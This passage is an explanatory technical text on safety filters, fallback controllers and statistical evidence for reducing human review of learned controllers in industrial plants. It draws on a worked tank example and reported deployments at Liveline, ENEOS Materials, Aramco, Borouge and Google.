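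The module therefore has to switch while the state is still recoverable. A common rule is to add a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. If the tank can gain at most 50 m³ an hour and the module checks it every six minutes, the margin is 5 m³.

Returning control to the learned policy also needs a rule. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module switches back once the system is safe and stable. If it switched back as soon as the state was barely recoverable, the policy could immediately push the process out of the recoverable range again, and the two controllers could keep alternating. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin for switching back.

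A complex fallback controller, such as a model predictive controller, is difficult to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this advance proof with checks while the system runs. In designs of this kind, the software tests a sequence of commands before it accepts the next command. If the test fails or takes too long, the system follows the last sequence that passed.

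### Changing the action as little as possible

Simplex discards the learned policy's whole action, even if a small correction would have made it safe. A predictive safety filter looks for that correction by solving this problem at every step:

minimise (u − u_L)²

subject to: after action u, a backup plan can keep the process inside the safety envelope

Here u_L is the action the learned policy proposes, and u is the action the equipment carries out. If u_L meets the condition, the smallest possible distance is zero and the filter changes nothing. If a policy sets several pumps at once, the filter minimises the sum of the squared changes.

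*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes how such a filter finds its backup plan. The filter starts from the measured state and uses a model to predict the result of each step in a possible plan. Every state and action in the plan must be within the limits and, in the basic version, in a region where the model is accurate. The plan must also end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the process safe indefinitely. If the filter can't find a new plan at the next step, it continues with the previous one, which already leads to those states.

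*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant with a fixed backup policy, which is easier to work through by hand. Suppose the tank holds 140 m³ at the start of hour 2, and output in hour 1 was 130 m³/h. The learned policy proposes 150 m³/h because the forecast shows a peak in hours 3 and 4. The filter allows for demand as low as 100 m³/h. The backup policy cuts output by 30 m³/h each hour until the level starts to fall.

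The proposal passes every fixed limit. An output of 150 m³/h is the plant's maximum, the change from 130 is within the limit of 30, and the tank would end the hour at 190 m³. But the backup plan could no longer prevent an overflow.

| Output in hour 2 | Stock after hour 2 | Backup output in hour 3 | Stock after hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m³/h | 190 m³ | 120 m³/h | 210 m³, over the limit |
| 145 m³/h | 185 m³ | 115 m³/h | 200 m³, at the limit |

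For any output u, the tank ends hour 2 with 140 + u − 100, or u + 40. The backup plan then cuts output to u − 30, so the tank ends hour 3 with:

(u + 40) + (u − 30) − 100 = 2u − 90

This must be no more than 200, so u can be at most 145. The permitted value closest to 150 is therefore 145, with a squared distance of 25. In hour 4, the backup plan would cut output to 85 m³/h and the level would fall.

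With the same information, Simplex would reject the proposal and hand control to the fallback, which would cut output to 100 m³/h. The filter keeps most of what the policy proposed, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that filters can chatter, making rapid, repeated corrections. It describes Simplex as a better fit for real-time systems with limited computing power.

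The filter's caution leaves less water in the tank when the peak does arrive. In hour 3 the policy proposes 150 m³/h again, but the filter still allows for demand of 100 m³/h and permits only 115. If demand is 180 m³/h in hours 3 and 4, the tank ends hour 4 with 85 m³ instead of the 130 m³ it would have held without the filter. That is above the lower limit of 40 m³ but leaves less for a longer peak. A method that TU Dortmund describes reduces this shortfall by adjusting the margin to the current uncertainty.

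A filter can also check a person's commands. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a professional driver tried to steer a full-size electric car out of a corridor. Near the edge, the filter often reversed the driver's steering command rather than only weakening it. A similar filter in a control room could stop an operator's override from emptying a tank, but it could also block a correct override if its model were wrong.

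### What the checks assume

A predictive filter's guarantee depends on its model of the process. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warned that even minor deviations from the model can leave the process in a state from which the filter can find no permissible plan. They therefore added a second calculation that always has a solution. It lets the process break some limits temporarily while guiding it back to a state where the original filter works.

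In the tank example, suppose a worn valve lets the plant cut output by only 20 m³/h in an hour instead of 30. After the filter permits 145 m³/h, the backup plan can cut output only to 125, and the tank reaches 210 m³. The filter's calculation was correct, but it was based on a cut of 30 m³/h that the plant could no longer make.

A faulty sensor can defeat several checks at once. If the level sensor reads 140 m³ when the tank holds 160 m³, the filter still permits 145 m³/h and the tank exceeds its limit within the hour. A Simplex module that uses the same sensor would also switch too late.

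Engineers can test how much error a filter tolerates. The car in the steering experiment stayed in its corridor even when the filter used somewhat incorrect values for tyre grip. In simulation, failures began at the next levels of error, which the researchers did not try on the real car. To account for uncertainty, *GURU* (2026), a proposed system for automating small nuclear reactors, would run about 100 varied physics simulations of each control action before sending the command to the equipment.

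Equipment can also check whether the model still matches the plant. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) tested this on a small water system by partly closing a valve to imitate a failing pump. Software compared the pump's speed with how quickly the tank filled. It classified most cases correctly, although it rated a few mild faults as serious. But the check worked only when the pump ran at more than 99% of its speed and the tank held between 5 and 8 litres. A fault that began outside those conditions would have gone unnoticed until they returned.

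### Output that is safe but wrong

None of these checks can detect an output that is within the limits but serves no purpose. The filter would have allowed both of plan A's increases in output before the factory's batch, because an overflow could still be prevented after each one. If the factory had then cancelled the batch, the filter would have cut output in hour 3 and prevented the overflow without anyone phoning the control room. But the tank would still have filled to 200 m³ to prepare for a peak that didn't happen.

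Tighter limits on the level wouldn't solve this, because the same stock of 180 m³ is right if the factory starts its batch and too high if it doesn't. The difference is in the factory's plans, which the plant's sensors don't measure. Wabersich and Zeilinger noted more generally in 2018 that a filter keeps a system safe but can't necessarily control it well.

A filter can hide a learned policy's faults. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) describes a policy that keeps proposing unsafe actions while a filter corrects them. The plant's records then show no violations, although the policy has learned nothing about safety. An operator who judged the policy by those records would trust it too much. She would need to know how often the filter intervened and how much it changed the proposed actions.

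### Trials on real equipment

Much of the research on filters has been tested only in simulation. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their 2018 filter on a simulated pendulum, and *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used simulations, including one of a four-tank process. A few recent trials have used real equipment.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a single-cylinder test engine. One unsuitable command could have severely damaged the engine. Nobody knew the safe limits in advance, so a measurement program started from safe settings and moved outward, recording where pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. It collected data from 68,000 combustion cycles.

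During training, a monitor compared each action the policy proposed with the nearest measured limits and pulled unsafe actions back towards the safe starting point. In one set of operating conditions, it replaced 88.5% of actions early in training, 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000. The policy improved partly because the training penalised unsafe proposals. The random variation that the researchers added for exploration may explain some of the remaining corrections.

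The monitor also took over when the policy failed to respond within 9 milliseconds. The policy met this deadline in more than 99.9% of cycles, but at 1,500 revolutions a minute, even a 0.1% failure rate would mean one late response every 80 seconds, so the fallback was a routine part of the system. The monitor offered no absolute guarantee, because the researchers had set the limits conservatively and deliberately tolerated small violations.

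*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Bosch of a safety filter on a real electric motor. Engineers can adjust how much of the remaining safety margin the motor may use in one step. A setting of 0.2 allows at most 20% per step, so the filter intervenes early and smoothly, while a setting of 1 makes it intervene only at the safety boundary. The motor's controller had to respond every 150 microseconds, and the filter needed at most 28.04 microseconds.

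The experiment is strong evidence that a filter can be fast enough for demanding equipment, but weaker evidence that it can make a learned policy safe, because the input was a sudden change in the requested voltage rather than a policy's output. The motor ran at constant speed and had a linear model with two state variables, while a chemical plant can have thousands of measurements. The experiment also didn't test whether the filter could bring the motor back from an unsafe state.

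The trial closest to everyday production is in a beverage plant. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control* (2025) reports that a learned system had controlled cleaning of the plant's equipment since July of that year. Software corrected actions that fell outside fixed constraints, including a minimum flow of 1.5 litres a second. The paper reports no safety violations in hundreds of production cycles and more than 37 stress tests. But these are the developers' own results in a preprint that no journal had reviewed, and the lack of violations doesn't show how often the software had to correct the system's actions.

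These trials are still far from certified use. Researchers often call a filter "certified" when they have proved mathematically that it works under stated assumptions. An independent assessor would also need evidence that those assumptions hold for a particular plant, with its worn valves and drifting sensors. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that developers of heating and cooling controllers don't report comfort in a common form. One study gives the effect in degrees, another the distance from the setpoint, and a third the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants. To make a controller certifiable, developers would have to state its safety envelope and report violations in the same terms as the guarantee.

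For now, a plant can probably justify fixed limits and independent interlocks more easily than a predictive filter. An assessor can test a 17°C minimum by entering 16°C and checking that the equipment rejects it, but has to examine the whole process model to judge whether the filter's backup plan will work.

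## What have plants that handed control to learned models reported?

Companies that let learned models run production equipment have mostly kept to the simpler checks, such as fixed limits, existing interlocks and an older control method that can take over. Reports describe steady operation, savings and no accidents. Nearly all come from the company that built the model, sometimes together with its customer.

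### Liveline's polymer lines

The most detailed account comes from Liveline Technologies, a Michigan company whose software controls lines that process plastics for the car industry. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has been in production since 2023 and manages more than 200 pairs of models on 10 lines. All five authors work for Liveline, which also funded the project.

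Each product has its own pair of learned models on each line. The first, a process model, takes the last 120 readings of signals such as barrel temperature and screw speed, and predicts the next 30 steps of results such as the dimensions of the part. The second is a policy that adjusts the setpoints. It learns by trial and error on the process model, so its early mistakes don't waste plastic.

Software also determines when to replace these models. Once a week, it checks for declining performance, changed equipment and products with enough new data for retraining. It trains several versions of the process model, tests them on production runs held back from training, and keeps the best. It then does the same for the policy. A new model goes live only if it beats the current one and meets fixed thresholds. Each product averages 3.2 retraining cycles a quarter, and 78% of retrained models pass,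 so a product gets a new model roughly every five weeks.

Liveline's engineers set the thresholds and the reward weights, but the software can put a policy into service without the approval that engineers give a PID controller's tuning. An operator may therefore have to supervise a new policy soon after learning how the previous one behaves.

A PID controller always runs in parallel and takes over if an operator overrides the learned policy, or if the policy is unavailable or produces a setpoint outside the permitted range.

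### A score that rewards familiar settings

When several policies compete, the software picks the one with the highest score:

S = 0.3R + 0.2C − 0.5|D|

R is the reward a policy earns for keeping predicted results close to their targets and within their limits. C is process capability, which measures how comfortably a product stays within its specification. D is the average difference between the setpoints the policy suggests and those in the plant's records, which reflect established practice. Gu and colleagues call D the operator-trust term, and it has the largest weight.

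Capability is the distance from the average result to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. Suppose a rubber seal must be between 9.4 and 10.6 mm wide. If the seals average 10.0 mm with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, capability is 0.6/0.3, or 2. If the average drifts to 10.3 mm, capability falls to 1.

The trust term can outweigh both measures of performance. Suppose all three quantities run from 0 to 1:

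| | Reward | Capability | Deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Policy B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The software would choose policy B, although policy A does better on reward and capability. Gu and colleagues set the weights to values that fitted operators' acceptance of policies at one plant, so the score is partly a prediction of what operators will accept.

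Gu and colleagues switched the term off at one plant for six months to see what it contributes. Operators overrode 23% of the policies, although all of these had met the thresholds for accuracy and capability. The evaluation covered only 15 policies, of which three would be 20% and four would be 27%, so the figure may count something other than policies. If operators overrode three or four of the 15, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 55%. The researchers also give no override rate for the same plant with the term on, so we can't tell how many overrides it prevents.

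They also don't report whether the operators were right to override the policies. If the overridden policies would have made worse parts, the term filters out bad policies, but if they would have made better parts, it discards improvements that operators might have accepted after a few weeks. In the retail experiments, both kinds of override occurred in the same company.

The term has a reasonable safety argument behind it, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the settings that the process model's training data cover, where the model is most reliable. But those settings can be wrong when conditions change. If a new batch of plastic is thicker than usual when it melts, it may need a different temperature, and an operator is less likely to question a setpoint that looks normal. The term makes operators more likely to accept a policy, but their acceptance is not evidence that the policy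 is safe.

The formula also misses deviations that cancel out, because D averages the differences with their signs. A policy that sets a barrel 10°C too hot half of the time and 10°C too cold the other half has an average deviation of zero, so it would score as perfectly familiar.

### What the 28–45% improvement compares

Liveline's main result is a 28–45% increase in capability over uncontrolled operation. Averaged over three plants, capability was 2.63 without control, 3.05 with a tuned PID controller and 3.37 to 3.81 with the learned policy. For a plant that already has a well-tuned PID controller, the relevant gain is the 10–25% over 3.05.

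Gu and colleagues calculated the result by feeding the recorded setpoints into their own process model; no line ran uncontrolled for this comparison. They compared all three methods on identical production runs, and a real run happens only once, so at least part of the comparison had to be simulated. On average, the process model predicted the direction of a change correctly 78% of the time. The policy trained on a model of this kind, so it may also have learned to exploit the model's errors, like the optimiser that picks a schedule because its cost was underestimated.

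The practical value of the gain is unclear too. A capability of 2.63 puts the nearer limit almost eight standard deviations from the mean, so a typical output would hardly ever go out of specification even without control. Some outputs may do much worse than this average capability, and the largest gains came on outputs that varied a lot without control. A steadier process could mean fewer rejected parts for those outputs, but Gu and colleagues give no scrap rates.

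They acknowledge that all of their figures come from one company's internal dashboards, without an outside audit.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

At the ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, whose fixed limits and interlocks were discussed earlier, a learned policy has moved valves in ways that no operator had thought of. Liveline's score would have penalised those moves. The plant belonged to JSR when the project began in 2020.

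The policy controls two valves on a column that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The valves have to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow can upset the balance quickly. Neither PID control nor more advanced automatic control had coped with this, so operators set the valves by hand.

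Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, built the policy and widened its authority in stages. It trained the policy on a simulator, then checked it against past operating data, including how it would have responded to earlier problems. Next, it ran the policy on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators also entered the policy's valve positions into the control system by hand before the policy took direct control. Their role changed from approving actions in advance to supervising the policy with the power to veto it.

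The policy then ran the valves for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the products met their standards and that "basically, no human intervention was required". The customer story adds that operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because its valve movements made them nervous. They had a veto, but evidently some of them felt they needed permission to use it. A phone call may be quick enough on a column that changes slowly, but on a faster process it could delay the veto until it is too late to help.

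The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year. ENEOS Materials then adopted the policy for regular use. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control and had no problems through temperature changes of about 40°C. This is a before-and-after comparison, so changes in production or equipment could explain part of the saving. Some of it is probably real, because the reduction is so large and a customer that pays for its steam would have little reason to keep a controller that wasted it.

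Yokogawa's accounts seem to conflict on how robust the policy was. The company announced in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. But its customer story says that a new version began operating in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown that followed the 35 days. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they describe the same one, the policy did not carry over unchanged, and the claim that it did was the main evidence that it could cope with a changed plant.

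The plant's staff said they were not worried because they could always stop the AI and return to normal operation. Before the policy took over, that meant experienced operators adjusting these valves by hand. Those operators no longer get that practice, and as Bainbridge's argument implies, their skill may fade the longer the policy works well. Staff also said that people could gain new know-how by watching the policy. That may help, but neither company has reported testing how well operators can still run the column.

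One of the staff put the policy's reliability at 100%. Someone who believes that has no reason to check it.

### Aramco's gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced that the same algorithm was in use at a much larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated policies were controlling acid gas removal. This process uses a liquid called amine to absorb hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, then uses steam to drive those gases out so that the plant can reuse the amine.

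The engineers again trained the policies on a simulator and connected them to the existing control system, which kept its safety functions. They handed over control in three phases, one section of the unit at a time, until the policies ran the core process. This gradual handover limits how much equipment a bad policy can affect, but it can't reveal problems that arise only when all sections interact.

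Yokogawa reported initial results of 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention, which it didn't quantify. A detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement quotes an Aramco executive on the company's plans for AI, but he doesn't confirm any of the savings.

Fewer manual interventions could mean that the policies left less to correct, or that operators were checking less, as people in the pasteurisation experiments did when they trusted a pump. To tell which, Aramco would need to know how many of the remaining problems its operators caught.

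Coverage in the trade press can make such a result look better supported than it is. Engineer Live's *AI agency* repeated the reported savings without adding any new measurements. Yokogawa had listed improved stability among its own initial results, but the article wrote that operators "report" it, which a reader could easily take for an independent account.

### Honeywell's pilot at Ruwais

There is even less evidence from the petrochemical complex at Ruwais, in Abu Dhabi. *Borouge, Honeywell collaborate for AI-powered autonomous operations* (Indian Chemical News, 2025) reported that the complex's owner, Borouge, and the control-system maker Honeywell announced the project in June 2025. The companies promised the industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation.

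Borouge declared the pilot a success in January 2026. Its announcement, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), says the results "indicate the potential" for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. The announcement doesn't give the measurements behind these projections, or say which equipment the software controlled and for how long.

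Ford (2026), writing for Honeywell in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, says that an AI agent found and corrected abnormal situations at Ruwais with minimal operator oversight. Correcting abnormal situations is a different job from holding a column steady. They are rare and varied, so a short pilot can include only a few of them, and they are when a wrong action does the most harm.

Honeywell describes the pilot as the latest step in a gradual progression that began with advice. Its Operations Assistant warns operators about alarms before they occur and suggests responses. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, the warnings came an average of 5–10 minutes early. Unaided participants took about that long to correct the simpler faults in the simulated formaldehyde plant, so the warnings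 could be valuable, depending also on how many are false and how many alarms arrive without one. Honeywell's accounts of the pilots give neither figure.

In June 2026, Honeywell introduced a product based on the Ruwais work and planned to sell it from the third quarter of that year (Honeywell, 2026). Borouge was still planning to "further demonstrate the potential" of the technology. Honeywell expects the product to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced operators run plants with a veteran's knowledge. Both changes would weaken human review, because operators would have less time for each check and less knowledge of their own to apply to it.

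### Google's data centres

Google moved from using a model for advice to giving one control earlier than any of these plants. In 2016, Google and DeepMind, its AI company, built a model that recommended settings for the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to apply each recommendation. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this saved about 40% of the energy used for cooling.

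Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the system was controlling the equipment directly. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picked the one that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. According to Cooling Post, the data centre's local control system verified the actions before carrying them out. ITOps Times counted eight safety mechanisms, and operators continued to supervise.

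Google let AI control the cooling in its data centres after feedback from their operators, according to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*. The operators may have wanted the change because approving a new decision every five minutes would be tedious. They can still take over if an action seems too risky.

MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge* reported that the energy saving under direct control rose from 12% at first to about 30% after nine months. The 40% saving from the advisory stage came from a different period and possibly different sites and baselines, so it is not good evidence that people did better with the final say. Google also owned both the model's developer and the data centres, so there was no separate customer to confirm the figures.

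*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) analyses a trial in which a learned policy and a rule-based controller each ran a real factory energy system. The policy ran stably, making a decision every three minutes. Its developers had allowed it only a fixed set of values for each setpoint, which made it more stable but left it less room to save energy. Although the researchers controlled the production mode, the demand for heat and the electricity use of other processes, the system started each experiment in a different state, which made the totals hard to compare. If a controlled experiment has this problem, a company's comparison of one year with another needs wide error margins, which a single percentage leaves out.

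### How practitioners describe giving up approval

The companies that widened a model's authority describe a smooth progression, but interviews suggest the process is less smooth. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, conducted in March and April 2026. The study is about generative AI in software engineering, so its evidence on process control is indirect, but two of the interviewees work in energy.

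Nearly all of the practitioners treated human approval as the current default, and many expected to move towards supervision. A consultant on underwater vehicles for energy companies wanted people to approve actions at first and then to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. His customers imagined an operator who presses one button to wake the vehicle and another to send it on a mission. He had to break this idea into about 250 parts and take each one seriously.

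He also described a trial in which engineers had extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its automatic kill switch stopped it. The earlier successful tests were valid evidence only about a vehicle with less authority. A plant has the same problem if it lets a policy write setpoints because its recommendations were good. The people approving those recommendations may have rejected the bad ones, so the results show how well the policy and the people did together.

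The other energy practitioner, from a renewable power company, advised more bluntly, "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it." The plants above did box in and prove their systems, using limits and staged trials. But not mentioning AI would be a poor way to treat control-room operators, who need to know what kind of system they are supervising to anticipate how it might fail.

An architect of driver-assistance systems for cars was the most sceptical. He thought methods for proving such systems safe were several steps behind their deployment, and that the industry was not yet trustworthy except in very limited uses. Cars meet a wider range of situations than a distillation column does, so his judgement may be too harsh for a single well-instrumented process. His judgement is more relevant to the Ruwais pilot, where the agent has to deal with whatever goes wrong.

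Suppliers are also cautious when describing plants that aren't running yet. Aker BP plans to start production in 2027 at Yggdrasil, a group of Norwegian oil and gas fields with three platforms, two of them normally unmanned. It hopes eventually to start them up with one button. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, wrote in POWER that human operators must keep the final authority and that fully autonomous operation remains a long-term vision. Ford likewise wants explicit rules for what an AI system may recommend, what it may execute and when people take precedence. The published accounts of Ruwais don't include the rules that applied there.

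### What a report of no incidents can show

Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents attributed to Liveline's models since 2023, and Yokogawa reports no observed problems in the year-long trial at Yokkaichi. These reports show that a learned policy can run real equipment for long periods, which many engineers would once have doubted. A policy that regularly pushed a column towards a dangerous state could hardly have run for a year and then won the customer's approval.

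Published reports don't show how often such projects fail, because companies choose what to publish. Suppose 20 plants each try a learned controller for a year, and each has a 10% chance of a serious failure. On average, 18 will finish without one. If those 18 announce their success and the other two switch the controller off without reporting it, readers see 18 successes and can't work out the 10% failure rate. Vendors have a reason to stay silent about a failed pilot, and so do customers that have to answer to regulators and neighbours.

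A company's safety record also depends on what it counts as an incident and how it assigns the cause. When a policy proposes a bad setpoint and the PID controller takes over, the company would usually have nothing to report. In an early Liveline deployment, the fallback took over because the policy's setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with, and production continued. The operators and the fallback deserve the credit for that incident-free record. A policy that slowly wastes energy or wears out a pump would also leave a clean safety record.

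A count of interventions would be more informative than a count of accidents. None of the reports from Liveline, Yokkaichi, Fadhili or Ruwais includes the number of times a person, an interlock or a fallback controller intervened per thousand hours of operation. Bedei and colleagues did publish similar data for their test engine, which showed that the safety monitor was still correcting the policy late in training. Nobody could have learned this from the condition of the engine.

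## How good a record justifies less review?

Plant managers who know how often people and equipment step in still have to decide whether they can review less. The decision depends on how reliable the machine is, judging by its record, and on whether reviewing its decisions is worthwhile. Even a machine that almost never fails may need review if one failure would wreck the plant. Review may not be worthwhile when failures are common if the reviewer rarely notices them.

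### What a clean record shows

Suppose a controller makes one decision an hour, and each decision has the same small chance q of being harmful, whatever happened before. The chance that n decisions in a row are all harmless is (1 − q)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any q that would give such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest q that remains satisfies:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The bound is the value of q that solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05. For small q, the natural logarithm of the left side is close to −qn, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so q is about 3/n.

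A year has 8,760 hours, so a year without a harmful decision shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 3.4 in 10,000 per hour. A machine that averaged three harmful decisions a year would still have a 5% chance of such a record. To get the bound down to 1 in 100,000 per hour, the plant needs 300,000 clean hours, or about 34 years. If there is one harmful decision in that time, the plant needs about 470,000 hours in total, or 54 years.

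More frequent decisions don't shorten the wait. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, which lowers the bound per decision to about 3 in 100,000. But it makes twelve decisions an hour, so the bound per hour stays the same.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels. For equipment that acts continuously, each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a safety instrumented system, it is a range of failures per demand, as set out in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024). The table also shows how long a clean record must be, by the rule of three, to reach the least strict end of each range.

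| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean years needed | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

IEC 61508 counts only dangerous failures, and many bad setpoints are merely wasteful. Even so, a clean year falls far short of the standard's lowest safety integrity level. The standard also doesn't let engineers claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary control system that they haven't designed to its requirements. A learned controller would need 34 clean years to show by its record alone that it had reached that limit.

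The per-demand figures are more practical because engineers can simulate thousands of emergencies for a shutdown system. A continuous controller is harder to test, since its next situation depends on what it did in the last one.

The controller's record still matters when there is a good shutdown system. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, points out that failures of an ordinary control system can increase how often the safety system behind it has to act. Suppose a shutdown system fails one time in 100 when it is needed. A controller that pushes the process to its limit once every ten years would then cause an accident about once every 1,000 years, while one that does so every year would cause an accident about once every 100 years.

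### Calm hours and storms

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but conditions in a plant usually change little from one hour to the next, so a model that performed well in the first hour will probably perform well in the second.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe dependence between trials using x, the chance that any one trial fails, and λ, the chance that a trial fails if the previous one did. The trials are independent if λ equals x. If λ is 1, every trial has the same result as the first, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − x however long the record is. A machine with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a million trials. No real plant is that extreme, but the calculation shows why repeating nearly the same test adds little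 evidence.

Suppose a waterworks has 40 hours of storms a year, spread over four storms, and its model doesn't fail in any of them. If each hour were an independent trial, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/40, or 7.5% per storm hour. But if one cause determines how the model performs throughout a storm, the year contains only four trials. The rule of three is too rough for so few, and the exact formula gives a bound of 53% per storm, which the year's 8,720 calm hours do not lower. A year without failures is therefore compatible with a model that fails in half of all storms.

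### What retraining does to the record

A record is evidence only about the model that produced it, and companies may replace that model long before the record is strong evidence. At the Liveline factories, where software retrains each product's models 3.2 times a quarter, a model stays in service for only about five weeks. Five weeks of continuous running without a failure, or 840 hours, support an upper bound on the failure rate of 3.6 in 1,000 per hour, which is equivalent to one failure every 12 days.

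Gu and colleagues report that changes in equipment or process triggered 68% of the retraining cycles, and declining performance triggered the other 32%. Most new models therefore go into use after the plant has changed too, so the old record comes from a different model and different plant conditions.

A company could add up the records of all its models. Ten lines running around the clock collect 87,600 hours a year, which would support a bound of 3.4 in 100,000 per hour. But that is an average over many models, and the operator has to supervise the newest one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an update can make a self-driving car less reliable even if its software is improving overall, and that a forecast based on the trend won't reflect this until the next failure.

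### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about a machine from its design and tests before it starts work. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the machine's operating record. But the standard method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and when the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can justify.

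Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million per hour. Of all the sets of probabilities that fit this belief, the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues proved which set that is.

Call the assessor's target rate ε, her confidence in it θ, and the bound she wants to establish p. For a clean record, the worst case contains only two possible machines. One fails at exactly the rate ε, because among machines that meet the target it is the least likely to stay clean. The other fails at a rate just above p, because among machines that miss the bound it is the most likely to look good. After n clean hours, the assessor's confidence in the bound is at least:

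θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With ε at 1 in a million and p at 1 in 100,000, reaching 95% confidence takes the following time:

| Confidence beforehand that the machine meets the target | Clean years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65 |
| 50% | 37 |
| 90% | 9.5 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. The usual calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. Someone who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles, while someone who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

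The last row of the table shows the method's main limit. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no record, because she believed the conclusion from the start. The method allows a shorter record only if other evidence makes up the difference, so the case for less review depends on how strong that evidence is. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simple safety equipment that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. Such equipment can justify strong confidence about dangerous failures, but not about decisions that are bad without being dangerous.

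The method also handles a new version of a machine, for which the assessor states how confident she is that it is no worse than the old one. In the plant example, suppose the company retrains the model just after it completes its 9.5 clean years. If the assessor is certain that the new model is no worse, the old record counts in full. If she is 99% confident, the new model needs another 2.8 clean years, and if she is 80% confident, it needs another 25.

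It is odd that she needs 25 years, when a fresh assessment with the original 90% belief would take only 9.5. She needs longer because she no longer has a direct belief about the new model's failure rate, only a weaker one about how it compares with the old model. A factory that replaces its models every five weeks could never collect 2.8 years of evidence on any of them. Its tests compare average performance on past runs, so they can't make anyone certain about rare failures either.

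Old evidence loses value even if only the weather changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car moves from winter to summer with its software unchanged. The share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 clean trials in winter replace only about 120 in summer. If the car moved from summer to winter instead, the assessor would have no good reason for that confidence, and the old trials could be worth even less.

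### When a record is too clean

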